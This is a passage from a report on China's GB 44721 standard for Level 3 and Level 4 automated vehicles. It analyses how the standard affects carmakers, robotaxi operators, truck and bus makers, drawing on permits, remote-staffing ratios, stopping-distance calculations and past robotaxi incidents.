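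Yu Tao, a vice-president of the carmaker XPeng, publicly rejected the claim on 20 June. He said that the published text did not mention lidar, and that it set the level of safety a system had to reach but left the engineering to manufacturers. XPeng had a commercial interest because it has moved towards camera-based systems, but others read the text the same way. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told 葛 and 肖 that the approved standard doesn't tie carmakers to one kind of sensor. Bork, in *New Standard for Autonomous Driving*, also reports that it prescribes no sensor type.

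A camera-only car must pass the same simulation, track and road tests as any other car, and its maker must show that it drives as safely as a competent, attentive person. That may be difficult in the conditions where cameras are weakest.

One of these is a small, dark object far ahead. A camera that spreads 3,840 pixels across a 120-degree view has 32 pixels per degree. At 150 metres, half a metre of burst tyre would be about 6 pixels wide, which is very little detail to work with at night. With a 30-degree lens, the tyre would be about 24 pixels wide. The carmaker could add a camera with the narrower lens, lower the top speed after dark, or both.

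The company also has to show what happens when its cameras fail together. If two cameras each miss an object once in 1,000 times, and their errors are independent, both miss it once in a million times. But if a tenth of the misses happen because low sun dazzles both cameras at once, both miss it about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. Adding a third camera of the same type that faces the same way wouldn't help much.

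Lidar or radar can reduce this problem because their errors have different causes from camera errors. But adding lidar doesn't guarantee safety, because heavy spray can weaken lidar and cameras together, and the software still has to choose which sensor's data to use when the readings conflict. Even a carmaker with a very good camera system might need to exclude low sun or heavy rain from the system's operating conditions to get approval, and customers then couldn't use it in those conditions.

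### Informing and training drivers

Manufacturers must explain to users the system's level, abilities and limits, and how it controls the car, as the motoring commentator 车市红点 (2026) notes in *智能驾驶“野蛮生长”时代终结*. The explanation should be specific enough to act on. For example, "the system will ask you to take over in heavy rain, and you will have about ten seconds" is much more useful to a driver than "the system may be unavailable in adverse weather".

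The standard also covers training, according to MIIT's summary. The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would go further by requiring manufacturers, importers or organizations acting for them to train owners and managers of automated vehicles, and to provide understandable manuals and videos on driving and emergencies.

A lesson at the dealership would reach the buyer but not other drivers, such as a spouse who may use the car more often or someone who later buys it used. A carmaker could keep Level 3 locked for each new driver profile until that person has watched a short film and practised taking back control at low speed. The dealer should keep a record of the lesson, though a signed form is weak evidence that anyone understood it.

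Carmakers have also advertised cars as "L2.9" or "quasi-L3", but China's scale has only whole levels. These labels are misleading because the driver of an "L2.9" car has to watch the road just as much as any other Level 2 driver. 车市红点 calls such labels meaningless under the new standard.

GB 44721 applies only to Level 3 and Level 4 systems, so a carmaker that calls its Level 2 car "L2.9" is more likely to get into trouble under other rules. The Level 2 standard has its own requirements on user information, and the quality campaign that began in August 2026 checks whether marketing matches what the car can do. The Supreme People's Court's September guidance also provides remedies for people harmed by false or misleading claims about the level of automation. Carmakers would be wise to stop using labels like "L2.9" now.

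### The two models with permits

Only two Level 3 models, Changan's Deepal SL03 and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S, had conditional approval as of October 2026, according to *我国获批L3级自动驾驶车型有哪些？* (汽车显微镜, 2026). Both received their permits in December 2025. The speeds and operators in the table come from *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026), an automatically generated summary of social media posts, so they need checking against the permits.

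| | Changan Deepal SL03 | Arcfox Alpha S |
|---|---|---|
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Roads | Inner Ring Expressway, parts of the New Inner Ring Expressway and others | Jingtai Expressway and other specified stretches |
| Top speed in Level 3 | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Lanes | One lane, in congested traffic | One lane |
| Operator | Chongqing Changan Chelian | Beijing Chuxing |

Private buyers can't get either model in its Level 3 form, because under the 2023 pilot scheme a carmaker applies jointly with an organisation that will use the vehicles. A safety officer has to sit in the driver's seat, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023) in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*. Members of the public can only try the system as passengers, by hailing one of the cars.

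The Arcfox has 34 sensors, including three lidars, and uses Huawei's driving system. BAIC said its validation covered the equivalent of more than 800,000 kilometres (轮胎上的印迹, 2026, *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布*). The word "equivalent" suggests that not all of this was ordinary road driving. Even 800,000 kilometres of road driving without a serious error would show only, by the rule of three, that such errors happen less than about once every 267,000 kilometres.

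It is hard to judge how well the cars have performed since then. Guo Shougang, who heads the MIIT department responsible for vehicles, discussed the pilot at a conference on 22 October 2026, but 经济参考报's account of his speech gives no figures for takeovers, crashes or distance driven in the two models. Those are the results other carmakers most need. Even with those figures, a year of driving in one lane at up to 80 km/h would provide little evidence of how well the cars would handle lane changes at 120 km/h.

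If the final text keeps the June draft's minimum abilities and makes no exception for traffic jams, both carmakers will have to add lane changing to these single-lane systems before the transition period ends, or stop producing the cars with Level 3.

### Models in testing

Guo said a second round of the approval pilot was under way but didn't name the companies. No further approval appears to have followed by early December.

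The most likely candidates are companies already in the scheme. In June 2024, MIIT and three other ministries selected nine groups for it, including those led by BYD, NIO, GAC, SAIC, FAW, Changan and BAIC. The groups could then prepare and test vehicles, but MIIT still had to approve each model.

In November 2025 Huawei announced trials of a Level 3 motorway system in seven cities: Shenzhen, Shanghai, Hefei, Beijing, Wuhan, Guangzhou and Chongqing. According to 轮胎上的印迹, the cars were the Aito M9, the Maextro S800, the Hyptec A800 and the Arcfox Alpha S. Four carmakers produce these models, and each would need its own approval even though Huawei supplies the driving system to all of them.

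Testing has since moved to higher speeds, as with the Xiangjie G9 in Beijing. Chongqing's rules of May 2026 set out how companies can test cars at Level 3 and above on the city's motorways. To find out whether a car has more than a test permit, a buyer can look for the model in MIIT's approvals, and then check on which roads and at what speeds it may use the system.

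## What robotaxi companies must change

Robotaxi companies in China have grown under city permits, which let them test vehicles or carry passengers on designated roads as a trial. The new standard instead applies through national approval of each vehicle model. Companies with cars already on the road first need to find out whether those cars must comply.

### Fleets that run on city permits

The standard alone probably doesn't require robotaxis with test or demonstration permits to comply on 1 July 2027, because those permits are not type approval. Nothing published so far orders companies to take existing robotaxis off the road on that date. But a city can make the national requirements a condition of its own permits, as Shanghai proposed to do in 2026.

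Xiamen's draft rules, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）* (厦门市工信局, 2026), define three stages: road testing, demonstration application and demonstration operation. Shanghai adds a fourth, commercial operation. The table follows Shanghai's consultation draft, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*.

| Stage | What the company may do | What Shanghai's draft requires of a Level 4 vehicle |
|---|---|---|
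| Road testing | Drive with test staff and equipment, but no passengers | Backup systems and a set of driving tests, but no national approval |
| Demonstration application | Carry volunteers or goods as a trial | The technical requirements for national approval of automated driving |
| Demonstration operation | Run a trial transport service | The city's separate rules for this stage |
| Commercial operation | Run an ordinary transport business | A listing in MIIT's vehicle catalogue or equivalent recognition, full registration and a transport licence |

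The final measures took effect on 30 October 2026. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, they kept conditions on vehicle approval, registration and transport licences for commercial services. Companies should check the other rows against the final text.

The requirement for demonstration applications could affect existing fleets most. From July 2027, GB 44721 will be the obvious source of the technical requirements for national approval. A Shanghai robotaxi carrying volunteers might then have to meet those requirements even without type approval. It is unclear whether the city would apply them to a car that already has a permit. The draft allows permit extensions of up to 18 months at a time after an inspection, and officials could well ask for more evidence then.

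A company running robotaxis on demonstration permits in June 2027 can probably keep them running in July. To turn the trial into an ordinary taxi business in Shanghai, it would need an approved model or the "equivalent recognition", which the draft does not define. It can't count on the transition period for existing models, because that covers only models with type approval. Even a robotaxi built from an approved car may not qualify, because the approval was for a car with a human driver.

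It is less clear whether the company could add 200 robotaxis of the same design in August 2027. The ban on non-compliant vehicles might apply to them, since the public summaries of the standard mention no exception for test vehicles. The company should ask MIIT before it orders them.

Many companies will probably run their older cars until the permits expire, then replace them with an approved model. A robotaxi that drives 200 kilometres a day covers 365,000 kilometres in five years, so rebuilding an old one to meet the standard may not be worth the money.

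City permits seem likely to remain in use alongside national approval. Xinhua reported on 25 November 2026, in an item on a regional news site, that MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments had issued new national rules for testing and demonstration. The rules reportedly simplify permit procedures and set more detailed duties on data retention, accident handling and remote monitoring. Companies should get the official text before relying on this brief summary.

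### Who counts as the manufacturer

Pony.ai and Toyota opened a robotaxi service to the public in Guangzhou on 16 November 2026 with a version of Toyota's bZ4X electric car. *Pony.ai, Toyota launch public L4 service with Gen-7 bZ4X Robotaxi in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026) reports that GAC Toyota, Toyota's joint venture with the Chinese carmaker GAC, builds the car on a production line. Pony.ai supplies the driving system, and the partners developed the backup controls together.

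As with Pony.ai's trucks, the vehicle maker would presumably count as the manufacturer, so GAC Toyota would have to submit the safety case, even though Pony.ai's engineers understand the driving software best. The companies also announced a plan in 2023 to put 1 billion yuan into a joint venture to develop, produce and operate the vehicle. They should decide early which company signs the application.

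A software company that buys finished cars and fits its own sensors has a harder task. Shanghai's draft lets a maker without a vehicle-production licence enter a car for road testing if the car passes the compulsory inspections for its type, except durability. But to operate commercially, the software company would need a licensed carmaker to take responsibility for the converted model, and a carmaker that had no part in the design may be reluctant to do so.

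The 2023 pilot scheme made the operator a joint applicant with the carmaker. 段, 王 and colleagues (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, concluded that a robotaxi company could in theory fill that role. The role's duties included monitoring the vehicles in real time, managing safety staff and bearing liability for crashes. The public summaries of GB 44721 describe no comparable role for operators.

The contract between a robotaxi company and its carmaker has to cover everyday operations as well as development. If Pony.ai found a dangerous fault at two in the morning, it would need the authority to stop the cars immediately. But it could not safely release a software fix by itself, because the carmaker has to decide whether the fix affects the safety case or the type approval. The carmaker needs someone on call to make that decision.

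### Handling failures without a driver

Sidley found that the February draft set out much more detailed requirements for Level 3 than for Level 4, and that its few numerical limits applied mostly to Level 3. The annex on Level 4 covered route planning, the driving task and detection in general terms. Robotaxis work in more varied places than motorway systems do, and a limit that suits one street may not suit the next. Robotaxi makers will have fewer figures to design to, so they will have to prove more in their safety cases.

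Sun Hang told 唐 that a Level 4 system has to start the minimal risk manoeuvre without relying on a driver in the car. For example, if a robotaxi's main computer fails while the car is in the middle lane of a city street at 50 km/h, a backup computer has to take over, check the lane beside the car, move across and stop out of the way of traffic.

Finding a suitable place to stop may be difficult. A bus stop, the mouth of a junction or the entrance to a fire station would be a bad choice, even if the car could reach it quickly. The robotaxi should therefore keep track of the next acceptable stopping place throughout the journey. If that place is 400 metres away and the car slows to 20 km/h, the backup brakes, steering, sensors and power supply have to work for 72 seconds to get there.

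Shanghai's draft also requires a Level 4 test vehicle to have a device to warn other drivers after a fault or crash, reflectors for use at night, and onboard storage for data it can't transmit. Before a company removes the safety officer, the vehicle must pass track tests with nobody on board and road tests with a safety officer in the driver's seat.

### Police and emergency vehicles

According to EVMagz, the February draft required Level 4 vehicles to give way to police, fire and other emergency vehicles and to be able to communicate with law enforcement. Companies should check the final text for the exact duties.

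Giving way can mean breaking a traffic rule. If an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, a human driver might edge over the stop line to let it through. A robotaxi that never crosses a stop line on red would block the ambulance. The company has to decide when the robotaxi may cross, how far it may go, and how it checks for pedestrians first. It also has to test whether the robotaxi can tell a siren behind it from one in the next street.

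A police officer's hand signals may contradict a green light. Shanghai's draft includes tests of whether a vehicle can detect priority vehicles or recognise traffic police, and at least ask for intervention. It also requires driverless vehicles to be able to receive emergency instructions from traffic police.

An officer may also need to speak to someone about an empty car. The company could fit an outside microphone and speaker, print a telephone number on the doors and have staff answer within seconds. Firefighters need to know how to switch the system off so the car doesn't move while they cut it open.

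### What remote staff may still do

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers and brakes it. Remote assistance does not include direct control of the vehicle, according to the American industry consortium AVSC (2023).

The June draft barred Level 4 systems from relying on remote assistance for the dynamic driving task, Ian reports. The February draft had allowed remote help with situations the system could not handle, including collisions, malfunctions and passengers' requests. It also required companies to monitor the communication link and manage the exchange of information. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance but does not detail the limits.

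The rule makes sense because a car that needs a remote operator to notice a child in the road is unsafe, however good she is at her job. If the pictures take 0.3 seconds to reach her, a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres before she sees them, and another 14 metres if she then needs a second to react. The connection may also fail in a tunnel or beside a crowded stadium.

Roadworks illustrate what she can do. In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi is carrying a passenger along a street with one lane in each direction. Cones close its lane for 40 metres, and it can only get past by crossing a solid line into the oncoming lane.

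The car detects the cones, slows down and stops before them on its own, with its hazard lights on. Its planning software finds no route that obeys the lane markings, so the car sends the control centre a request with its camera pictures and position. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes the same basic sequence, in which the vehicle detects something unusual and requests guidance on how to proceed.

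A remote assistant looks at the pictures and sees workers, a closed lane and a temporary sign directing traffic to the left. She confirms that the car may cross the solid line, marks a path around the cones and tells the passenger why the car has stopped.

The car still does the driving. It waits for a van to pass in the other direction, checks that the lane is clear and moves off at 10 km/h. When a cyclist appears halfway along, it brakes. It must do this even if the assistant has looked away or the connection has failed. It must also reject her path if she has overlooked a trench beside the cones.

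The company can test whether the system relies on its remote assistants by cutting the connection at each step. If the car hasn't moved off yet, it should stay still or reverse to a safer place. If it is already passing the roadworks, it should finish the manoeuvre or stop clear of oncoming traffic. If cutting the connection causes a crash, the assistant was doing part of the driving task.

City rules may require remote control as well as remote advice. Shanghai's draft says driverless test vehicles must have both remote assistance and remote control. A Chongqing regulation in force since 1 November 2026 expressly includes remote takeover by a safety officer, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. A company can probably satisfy both the city and the national rule by keeping remote driving for moving stranded cars slowly, while proving in its safety case that the cars can reach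 a safe stop without it. It should still check whether the final standard limits remote driving as well as remote assistance.

### How many people a fleet needs

Remote staff are a large part of a robotaxi's running costs, and so far cities have set how many are required. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allowed remote monitoring of driverless taxis, but required a trained person on board most other automated passenger and freight vehicles. Shanghai's October 2026 measures require one remote safety officer per driverless vehicle, which a company can reduce to one for every three vehicles with the city's approval. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, has required at least one for every three since September.

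The table shows what these ratios mean for 1,000 robotaxis in service at the same time. It assumes a 40-hour week and leaves out holidays, sickness and training. Neither city allows the ratio in the last row, which is included for comparison.

| Vehicles per remote officer | Officers on duty at once | Staff for 16 hours a day | Staff for 24 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 4,200 |
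| 3 | 334 | about 940 | about 1,400 |
| 20 | 50 | 140 | 210 |

The number of vehicles each remote officer is allowed to cover could determine whether a robotaxi makes money. At one officer per vehicle, the company needs as many officers as an ordinary taxi firm needs drivers. Assuming, for illustration, that each officer costs 100,000 yuan a year, round-the-clock cover costs about 1,150 yuan per car per day. That falls to about 380 yuan with one officer for three cars, and about 58 yuan with one for 20.

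Under Shanghai's draft, a remote safety officer must be able to monitor a vehicle and take control promptly in an emergency, which is more than the assistant in the roadworks example does. Candidates need at least three years' driving experience, no record of drink-driving or drug-driving, and experience of operating automated vehicles remotely. It may be hard to recruit 1,400 such officers in one city.

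A model with national approval might still have to meet Shanghai's staffing ratio, because the city's draft counts commercial operation as part of the "testing and demonstration" it regulates. The city would have a reason to keep the ratio at first, since it gives some protection against failures that the approval tests missed.

Large fleets would be very hard to run if cities kept requiring one remote officer for every three cars. Sidley cites an estimate that China will have 500,000 robotaxis on its roads by 2030. Running that many day and night would take about 700,000 remote officers at the current ratio, so anyone who forecasts a fleet of that size is assuming that cities will relax the rule.

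Companies also need people near the cars. Shanghai's consultation draft gave them two hours to send staff to a driverless vehicle that could no longer move, but the final measures cut this to 15 minutes. If this means staff must arrive within 15 minutes, not just set off, and they travel at 20 km/h through traffic, they can start no more than 5 kilometres away. A service area of 500 square kilometres would then need at least seven bases even if staff could drive in a straight line to every car, and more on real streets.

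### Shanghai's taxi ordinance

A robotaxi company may also need to meet the rules for ordinary taxis. Shanghai adopted a new taxi ordinance on 20 November 2026, and local television reported that it would take effect on 20 December. The details here come from the October draft because the final wording could not be verified for *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

That draft, reprinted in 财联社's *上海：拟依法有序推动自动驾驶技术在出租汽车行业的应用* (2026), would promote the lawful, safe and orderly use of automated driving in the taxi trade. It would also cap the total number of taxis, including cars booked through an app. Taxi companies would get free, eight-year operating rights through public tenders and could not transfer them.

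Each taxi would need a transport certificate and local registration as a passenger vehicle for hire. A robotaxi on temporary test plates would not qualify. The draft also requires taxi drivers to hold a professional certificate, which makes little sense for a car without a driver. The city would have to treat robotaxis separately or specify who must hold the certificate.

A city's cap on taxi numbers could limit a company's fleet even after its model has national approval. If the city allows 500 more taxis and the company has 1,000 approved robotaxis ready, the company may have to delay half of them or deploy them elsewhere.

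### Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide

Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide are among the main robotaxi operators in China. Their services run in cities including Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Wuhan, EVMagz reports. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world's commercial robotaxi fleet will grow from about 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to about 1 million in 2030.

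Pony.ai aims to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026, which would be a large fleet by that measure. It now runs services with Toyota in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The company told 潘 that individual vehicles in Guangzhou and Shenzhen already make an operating profit, and that sharing fleets with partners brings in substantial revenue. A profit per vehicle doesn't necessarily cover the cost of developing the system.

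In October 2026 the company also announced plans to expand in Britain, first in London and then in Manchester. It will supply the driving system, a company called Verne will manage the fleet, and passengers will book through Uber.

Pony.ai expects the standard to help it expand in China. A representative told Pan (潘) that common test methods and measures would let the company use one system of evidence in many cities, which should lower its compliance costs. The company told Economic Information Daily (经济参考报) that the standard was the start of large-scale approval for Level 4.

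Shanghai's draft partly supports the first claim, because officials may shorten the application and reduce the tests for a company that has qualified elsewhere or whose vehicle is already in the national approval pilot. But even with a common vehicle test, the staffing ratios, taxi quotas and permitted roads that apply to Pony.ai can still differ from place to place. Its representative acknowledged that how local rules fit with the standard would become more important.

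Like Pony.ai, Baidu and WeRide must choose between staying on city permits and finding a manufacturer to take a model through national approval. Baidu operates in Beijing's demonstration zone, where more than 1,500 vehicles of eight kinds, from robotaxis to street sweepers, have driven over 70 million kilometres. Neither company appears to have explained publicly how the standard will affect its Chinese fleet.

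### Incidents before the standard

Ian attributes the tougher approach partly to high-profile robotaxi incidents in China and abroad, without naming any. Three Chinese cases from 2025 and 2026 involved different kinds of failure.

In August 2025 an Apollo Go robotaxi carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. A competent and attentive driver would normally avoid an open pit, so a car that fell into one would not meet the standard's benchmark. The track tests include roadworks, but a car can pass a test with neatly placed cones and still fail to detect a hole with a broken fence. The safety case would help only if the company had listed missing road surface as a hazard.

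In December 2025 a robotaxi operated by Hello, best known for shared bicycles, hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, in Hunan province. The standard's tests cover pedestrians, and the February draft also required the system to reduce the severity of a collision and stop afterwards. Those rules should make such a crash less likely, but they can't rule it out, especially if a person's position or movement differs from anything in the tests.

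The third case, on 31 March 2026, came after the first draft. Many Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, and police preliminarily attributed this to a system failure. The standard would require each car to move out of the way of traffic before stopping, which would have reduced the disruption if the cars could still steer and detect their surroundings. But the third-party tests examine a vehicle model, so they might miss a fault in a shared server that appears only when hundreds of cars depend on it.

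Sidley reports that safety concerns had also led Beijing and some other cities to pull back from allowing unrestricted automated operations by April 2026. It mentions allegations that the authorities censored reports of deadly crashes. If they are true, any public list of incidents would be incomplete.

Shanghai's draft would require a company to suspend activity after a crash that hurts someone or sets off an airbag. The company would have 24 hours to report the crash and five days to submit an analysis. That could prevent a second crash from the same fault, provided the company checks its whole fleet for the cause.

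A mass stoppage would also test whether the staffing rules are adequate. If 100 cars in a fleet of 1,000 stopped at once and each took a crew 20 minutes to clear, including travel, 20 crews would need an hour and 40 minutes to clear them all. A robotaxi company should therefore rehearse the loss of its servers with a large part of its fleet, and make sure each car can reach a safe place using only its onboard equipment.

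## What truck and bus makers must change

Trucks and buses have to meet the same standard as passenger cars with the same level of automation. The public summaries mention no separate rules for heavy vehicles, so their makers face the same company inspection, safety case and third-party tests. Gasgoo's *Commercial Vehicle Smart Driving Finally Welcomes Passenger Car Players* (2026) lists variable loads, braking distances and trailer movement as reasons truck makers can't simply copy passenger-car technology.

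### Stopping a loaded truck

The stopping-distance formula from the cyclist example also works for trucks. The braking delays and rates below are assumptions. The car's brakes take 0.4 seconds to act, then slow it at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. The loaded truck's brakes take 0.9 seconds, partly because compressed air takes time to reach the trailer's brakes, then slow it at 5 metres per second squared on a dry road and 3 on a wet one.

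| Road and speed | Car | 49-tonne truck |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 80 km/h | 44 m | 69 m |
| Dry, 100 km/h | 66 m | 102 m |
| Wet, 80 km/h | 58 m | 102 m |
| Wet, 100 km/h | 88 m | 154 m |

Truck tyres usually grip less well than car tyres, and truck brakes have to absorb far more energy, about 12 megajoules in a stop from 80 km/h compared with 0.5 for a two-tonne car. Weight alone doesn't explain the difference in stopping distance, because a heavier vehicle also presses its tyres harder onto the road. On a long descent, the truck's brakes may already be hot when the emergency begins. A 5% downhill slope would also increase the truck's stopping distance at 80 km/h on a wet road to about 118 metres.

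If a car and a truck are both travelling at 80 km/h on a dry road and recognise a fallen crate 60 metres ahead, the car stops 16 metres short of it, while the truck hits it at about 35 km/h.

The truck therefore needs sensors with a longer range. At 100 km/h in the rain, it needs 154 metres to stop, and it travels another 28 metres if the software takes a second to confirm what it has detected, about 180 metres in all. The maker has to prove that the system can detect small, dark objects at that range too. The maker could instead lower the top speed. If the system reliably recognises obstacles at 120 metres, the car in this example could drive at up to 118 km/h in the rain, but the truck at only 87 km/h.

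A separate mandatory standard on automatic emergency braking for heavy vehicles may soon cover part of this problem. Its March 2026 consultation draft would replace a recommended standard from 2019.

### Finding somewhere to stop

A heavy truck usually drives in the right-hand lane, so it often has fewer lanes to cross than a car to reach the hard shoulder. But it needs a much bigger space. A lay-by long enough for a car may leave the back of a 17-metre truck in the traffic, and soft ground beside the road may not hold the truck's weight.

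If the next suitable place to stop is 2 kilometres away and the truck slows to 40 km/h, its backup systems have to last three minutes. The brakes must then hold the truck on a slope.

Truck makers should design lane changes to leave a larger gap when the vehicle behind is heavy, even if the final standard does not require one. The June draft sets a limit of 3 metres per second squared on how hard the vehicle behind may have to brake. That is firm braking for a car, but for the loaded truck in the example it is a full emergency stop on a wet road.

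### Loads and trailers

A truck may leave a depot with 30 tonnes of steel and come back empty. The driving system needs to account for the load, because a loaded truck takes longer to stop and may roll over in a bend that an empty one can take safely. But the wheels of an empty trailer can lock and make it swing out. The system could get the weight from sensors in the suspension, then check it against how quickly the truck accelerates.

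Trailers also complicate the safety case. They belong to a separate vehicle category from M and N, and a tractor unit may pull several in a week, some owned by other companies. The manufacturer should state which types it has tested and prevent the system from starting with any other. It also has to show that the tractor's sensors can see past the trailer, which blocks more of the view on one side when the truck turns.

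MIIT's announcement does not specify whether third-party bodies must test trucks loaded, empty or both. China Daily's *Commercial vehicle safety gets a reboot with smart features* describes a Chinese assessment of commercial vehicles that covers braking and emergency avoidance with full loads and trailers. A truck maker should run at least these tests for its own safety case, because testing an empty truck on a dry track would reveal little about how a loaded one performs in the rain.

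Commercial vehicles may also need new radio equipment to communicate directly with other vehicles and roadside equipment. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that this requirement appears in descriptions of a draft transport ministry standard. The requirement would apply to newly built vehicles from about 25 months after the standard takes effect. The draft is still under review, so manufacturers should check its wording before choosing hardware.

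### Pony.ai's fourth-generation trucks

Pony.ai is aiming for Level 4. The company's own account, *Scaling Autonomous Freight*, says production of its fourth-generation heavy trucks is under way and the company expects to deploy 500 to 1,000 of them in China over two to three years. They will carry long-haul freight and bulk commodities and work in ports, with dozens planned for Mawan Port in Shenzhen. Their driving hardware costs about 70% less than the previous generation's.

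One model is the electric T9, which Pony.ai developed with the state-owned carmaker GAC. The first production trucks left the factory on 29 October 2026. Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, said the partners would scale production to 1,000 T9s in two to three years, according to 新浪汽车's *广汽领程与小马智行联合研发，T9 ROBOTRUCK在广州从化正式下线* (2026). Pony.ai has also developed fourth-generation trucks with the truck maker SANY.

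The T9 has nine lidars, three radars and 13 cameras, with backups for steering, braking, communication, power, computing and sensing. 新浪汽车's *小马智行亮相汉诺威商用车展 第四代广汽领程T9自动驾驶重卡发布* (2026) reports that the partners signed their agreement on 16 April and unveiled the tested truck on 14 September. Because five months is very quick, an inspector would want to know how much of the evidence came from this truck and how much from earlier ones with different brakes and steering.

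A truck can leave the production line without national approval for driverless use, and the T9 does not appear to have that approval yet. If Pony.ai deploys its trucks at a steady pace from August 2026, more than half will enter service after the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. The truck makers should therefore prepare for approval now, even if the first vehicles run on local test permits.

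Those permits can be demanding. Shenzhen's Pingshan district requires at least 10 million yuan of liability insurance, or an equivalent guarantee, for each vehicle that tests on motorways.

The manufacturer must also show how the system ages. Pony.ai gives a design life of 20,000 operating hours or up to 1 million kilometres. A truck running 20 hours a day would reach 20,000 hours in less than three years, so the safety case should cover worn brakes and scratched sensors as well as new ones.

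AsiaOne's *China's Pony.ai unveils latest robotruck model as it targets European sales* (2026) reports that Pony.ai is also talking to European governments and possible customers about road tests.

### Other freight companies

Most automated driving by trucks on Chinese motorways is still driver assistance. Inceptio, a supplier of truck-driving systems, said in September 2026 that its customers had driven more than 1 billion kilometres with its system. The courier company STO Express drove over 150 million of them. Those trucks have a driver who watches the road, so GB 44721 does not apply to them.

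Trunk Technology started in ports and industrial parks and has since moved into motorway freight and city transport. Its June 2026 draft prospectus reports that it has delivered 1,283 automated trucks. Shaanxi Auto, a truck maker, has both driver-assistance and self-driving products. One of its engineers told Xinhua, in *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* (2026), that trucks assist a driver on long motorway journeys and drive themselves in ports, mines and logistics parks.

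| Company | Main approach | Position in 2026 | What it means for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inceptio | Driver assistance | More than 1 billion km driven | Outside GB 44721 while a driver supervises |
| Zhuoyu | Driver assistance | Hundreds of heavy trucks on express delivery routes | Same as Inceptio |
| PlusAI's Chinese business | Driver assistance | More than 100 trucks delivered to SF Express in 2025 | Same as Inceptio |
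| Shaanxi Auto | Driver assistance on motorways, driverless trucks on closed sites | Both in commercial use | Driverless trucks would need Level 4 approval for ordinary use on public roads |
| Trunk Technology | Level 4 | 1,283 trucks delivered | Level 4 approval for ordinary use on public roads |
| KargoBot | Convoys led by a driver, plus a new Level 4 vehicle | Hundreds of trucks, with a goal of tens of thousands | The following trucks would need Level 4 approval if nobody on board can take over |

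Level 3 is largely missing from these plans. A Level 3 truck would still need a driver who is awake and ready to take over, so the freight company would pay for backup brakes and a safety case without saving the driver's wages. Level 3 might reduce driver fatigue, but ordinary driver assistance already reduces it somewhat.

According to Gasgoo, the truck maker FAW Jiefang once planned to finish developing Level 3 by 2018, Level 4 by 2020 and Level 5 by 2025. Driverless long-haul freight is still not operating at scale, which is a good reason to be cautious about the industry's current targets.

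### Convoys with a driver in front

42HOW's *Can L4 Freight Achieve Sustainability Without Burning Money?* reports that in KargoBot's convoys, an experienced driver at the wheel acts as "captain" and makes decisions for the whole group. This allows one person to move several loads. The driver can also deal with a police officer or a closed road, which would be difficult for a truck with nobody aboard.

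In a convoy, the standard would not cover the lead truck if a person drives it, with or without driver assistance. But a following truck with nobody on board has to handle its own failures. Its safety case would need to cover a broken radio link, a car cutting in, and a mistake by the lead driver.

Different loads make the gaps between trucks hard to set. Suppose the leader brakes from 80 km/h at 5 m/s², and a heavier truck behind it starts braking 0.3 seconds later and can manage only 4 m/s². The heavier truck needs 19 metres more to stop, so it would hit the leader if the gap were 15 metres.

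It is unclear how inspectors would treat the lead driver's role. A following truck that cannot stop safely without instructions from the leader might break the June draft's rule against relying on remote assistance. KargoBot and its truck makers should settle this with MIIT before they finalize the design. KargoBot is also working on a Level 4 vehicle with the chip maker Horizon Robotics, and planned to begin production and pilots in the first half of 2026, according to SMM's *KargoBot.ai, Horizon Robotics forge strategic alliance to scale L4 autonomous trucking*.

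Even if a truck has type approval, the transport ministry's 2023 guidelines on onboard staff might still prevent a freight company from running it empty of people.

### Automated buses

Hard braking that protects a pedestrian can injure passengers standing on a bus. Once the brakes are on, a bus travelling at 40 km/h stops in about 10 metres if it slows at 6 metres per second squared, but needs about 41 metres at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared. The automated driving system therefore has to anticipate hazards earlier than a robotaxi's would, while still being able to make a full emergency stop.

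A driverless bus also has to detect a coat caught in the door and assess whether passengers can get out safely after a breakdown. Stopping on a motorway hard shoulder may be acceptable for a truck with nobody on board but dangerous for a bus with 40 passengers who want to get off.

Dedicated bus lanes would make automated driving easier. In an earlier consultation draft of its guidelines, the transport ministry encouraged automated buses on closed rapid-transit routes and urged caution about automated coach services. The government's industry plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for demonstrations of automated buses. Local rules can still exclude some services. In Shenzhen, a vehicle may not work as a school bus or carry dangerous goods while its automated driving system is active, unless another law or regulation allows it.

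Chinese bus companies are also seeking business abroad. Ma reports that MOGOX, which develops automated driving systems, partnered with Singapore's ComfortDelGro Bus in July 2026.

### Low-speed delivery and cleaning vehicles

Local authorities generally handle four-wheeled delivery carts separately from trucks. Pingshan's rules define a functional driverless vehicle as one with no cab or driver's seat and a system at Level 4 or above. It may use most public roads in the district, but not motorways or urban expressways.

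The categories vary even within Shenzhen, where Pingshan district's rules include driverless cleaning vehicles but Longgang district's do not. Yantai's rules include shuttles, delivery vehicles and cleaning vehicles. In October 2026 Jining deleted a provision that had allowed exploratory tests of such vehicles outside the usual number-plate system, though this did not ban them.

Driverless delivery vehicles still have to pass tests. Beijing's trial assessment requires records of each vehicle's position, speed, braking and driving mode, along with video of its surroundings and of any remote control. The results are unlikely to count towards type approval under GB 44721.

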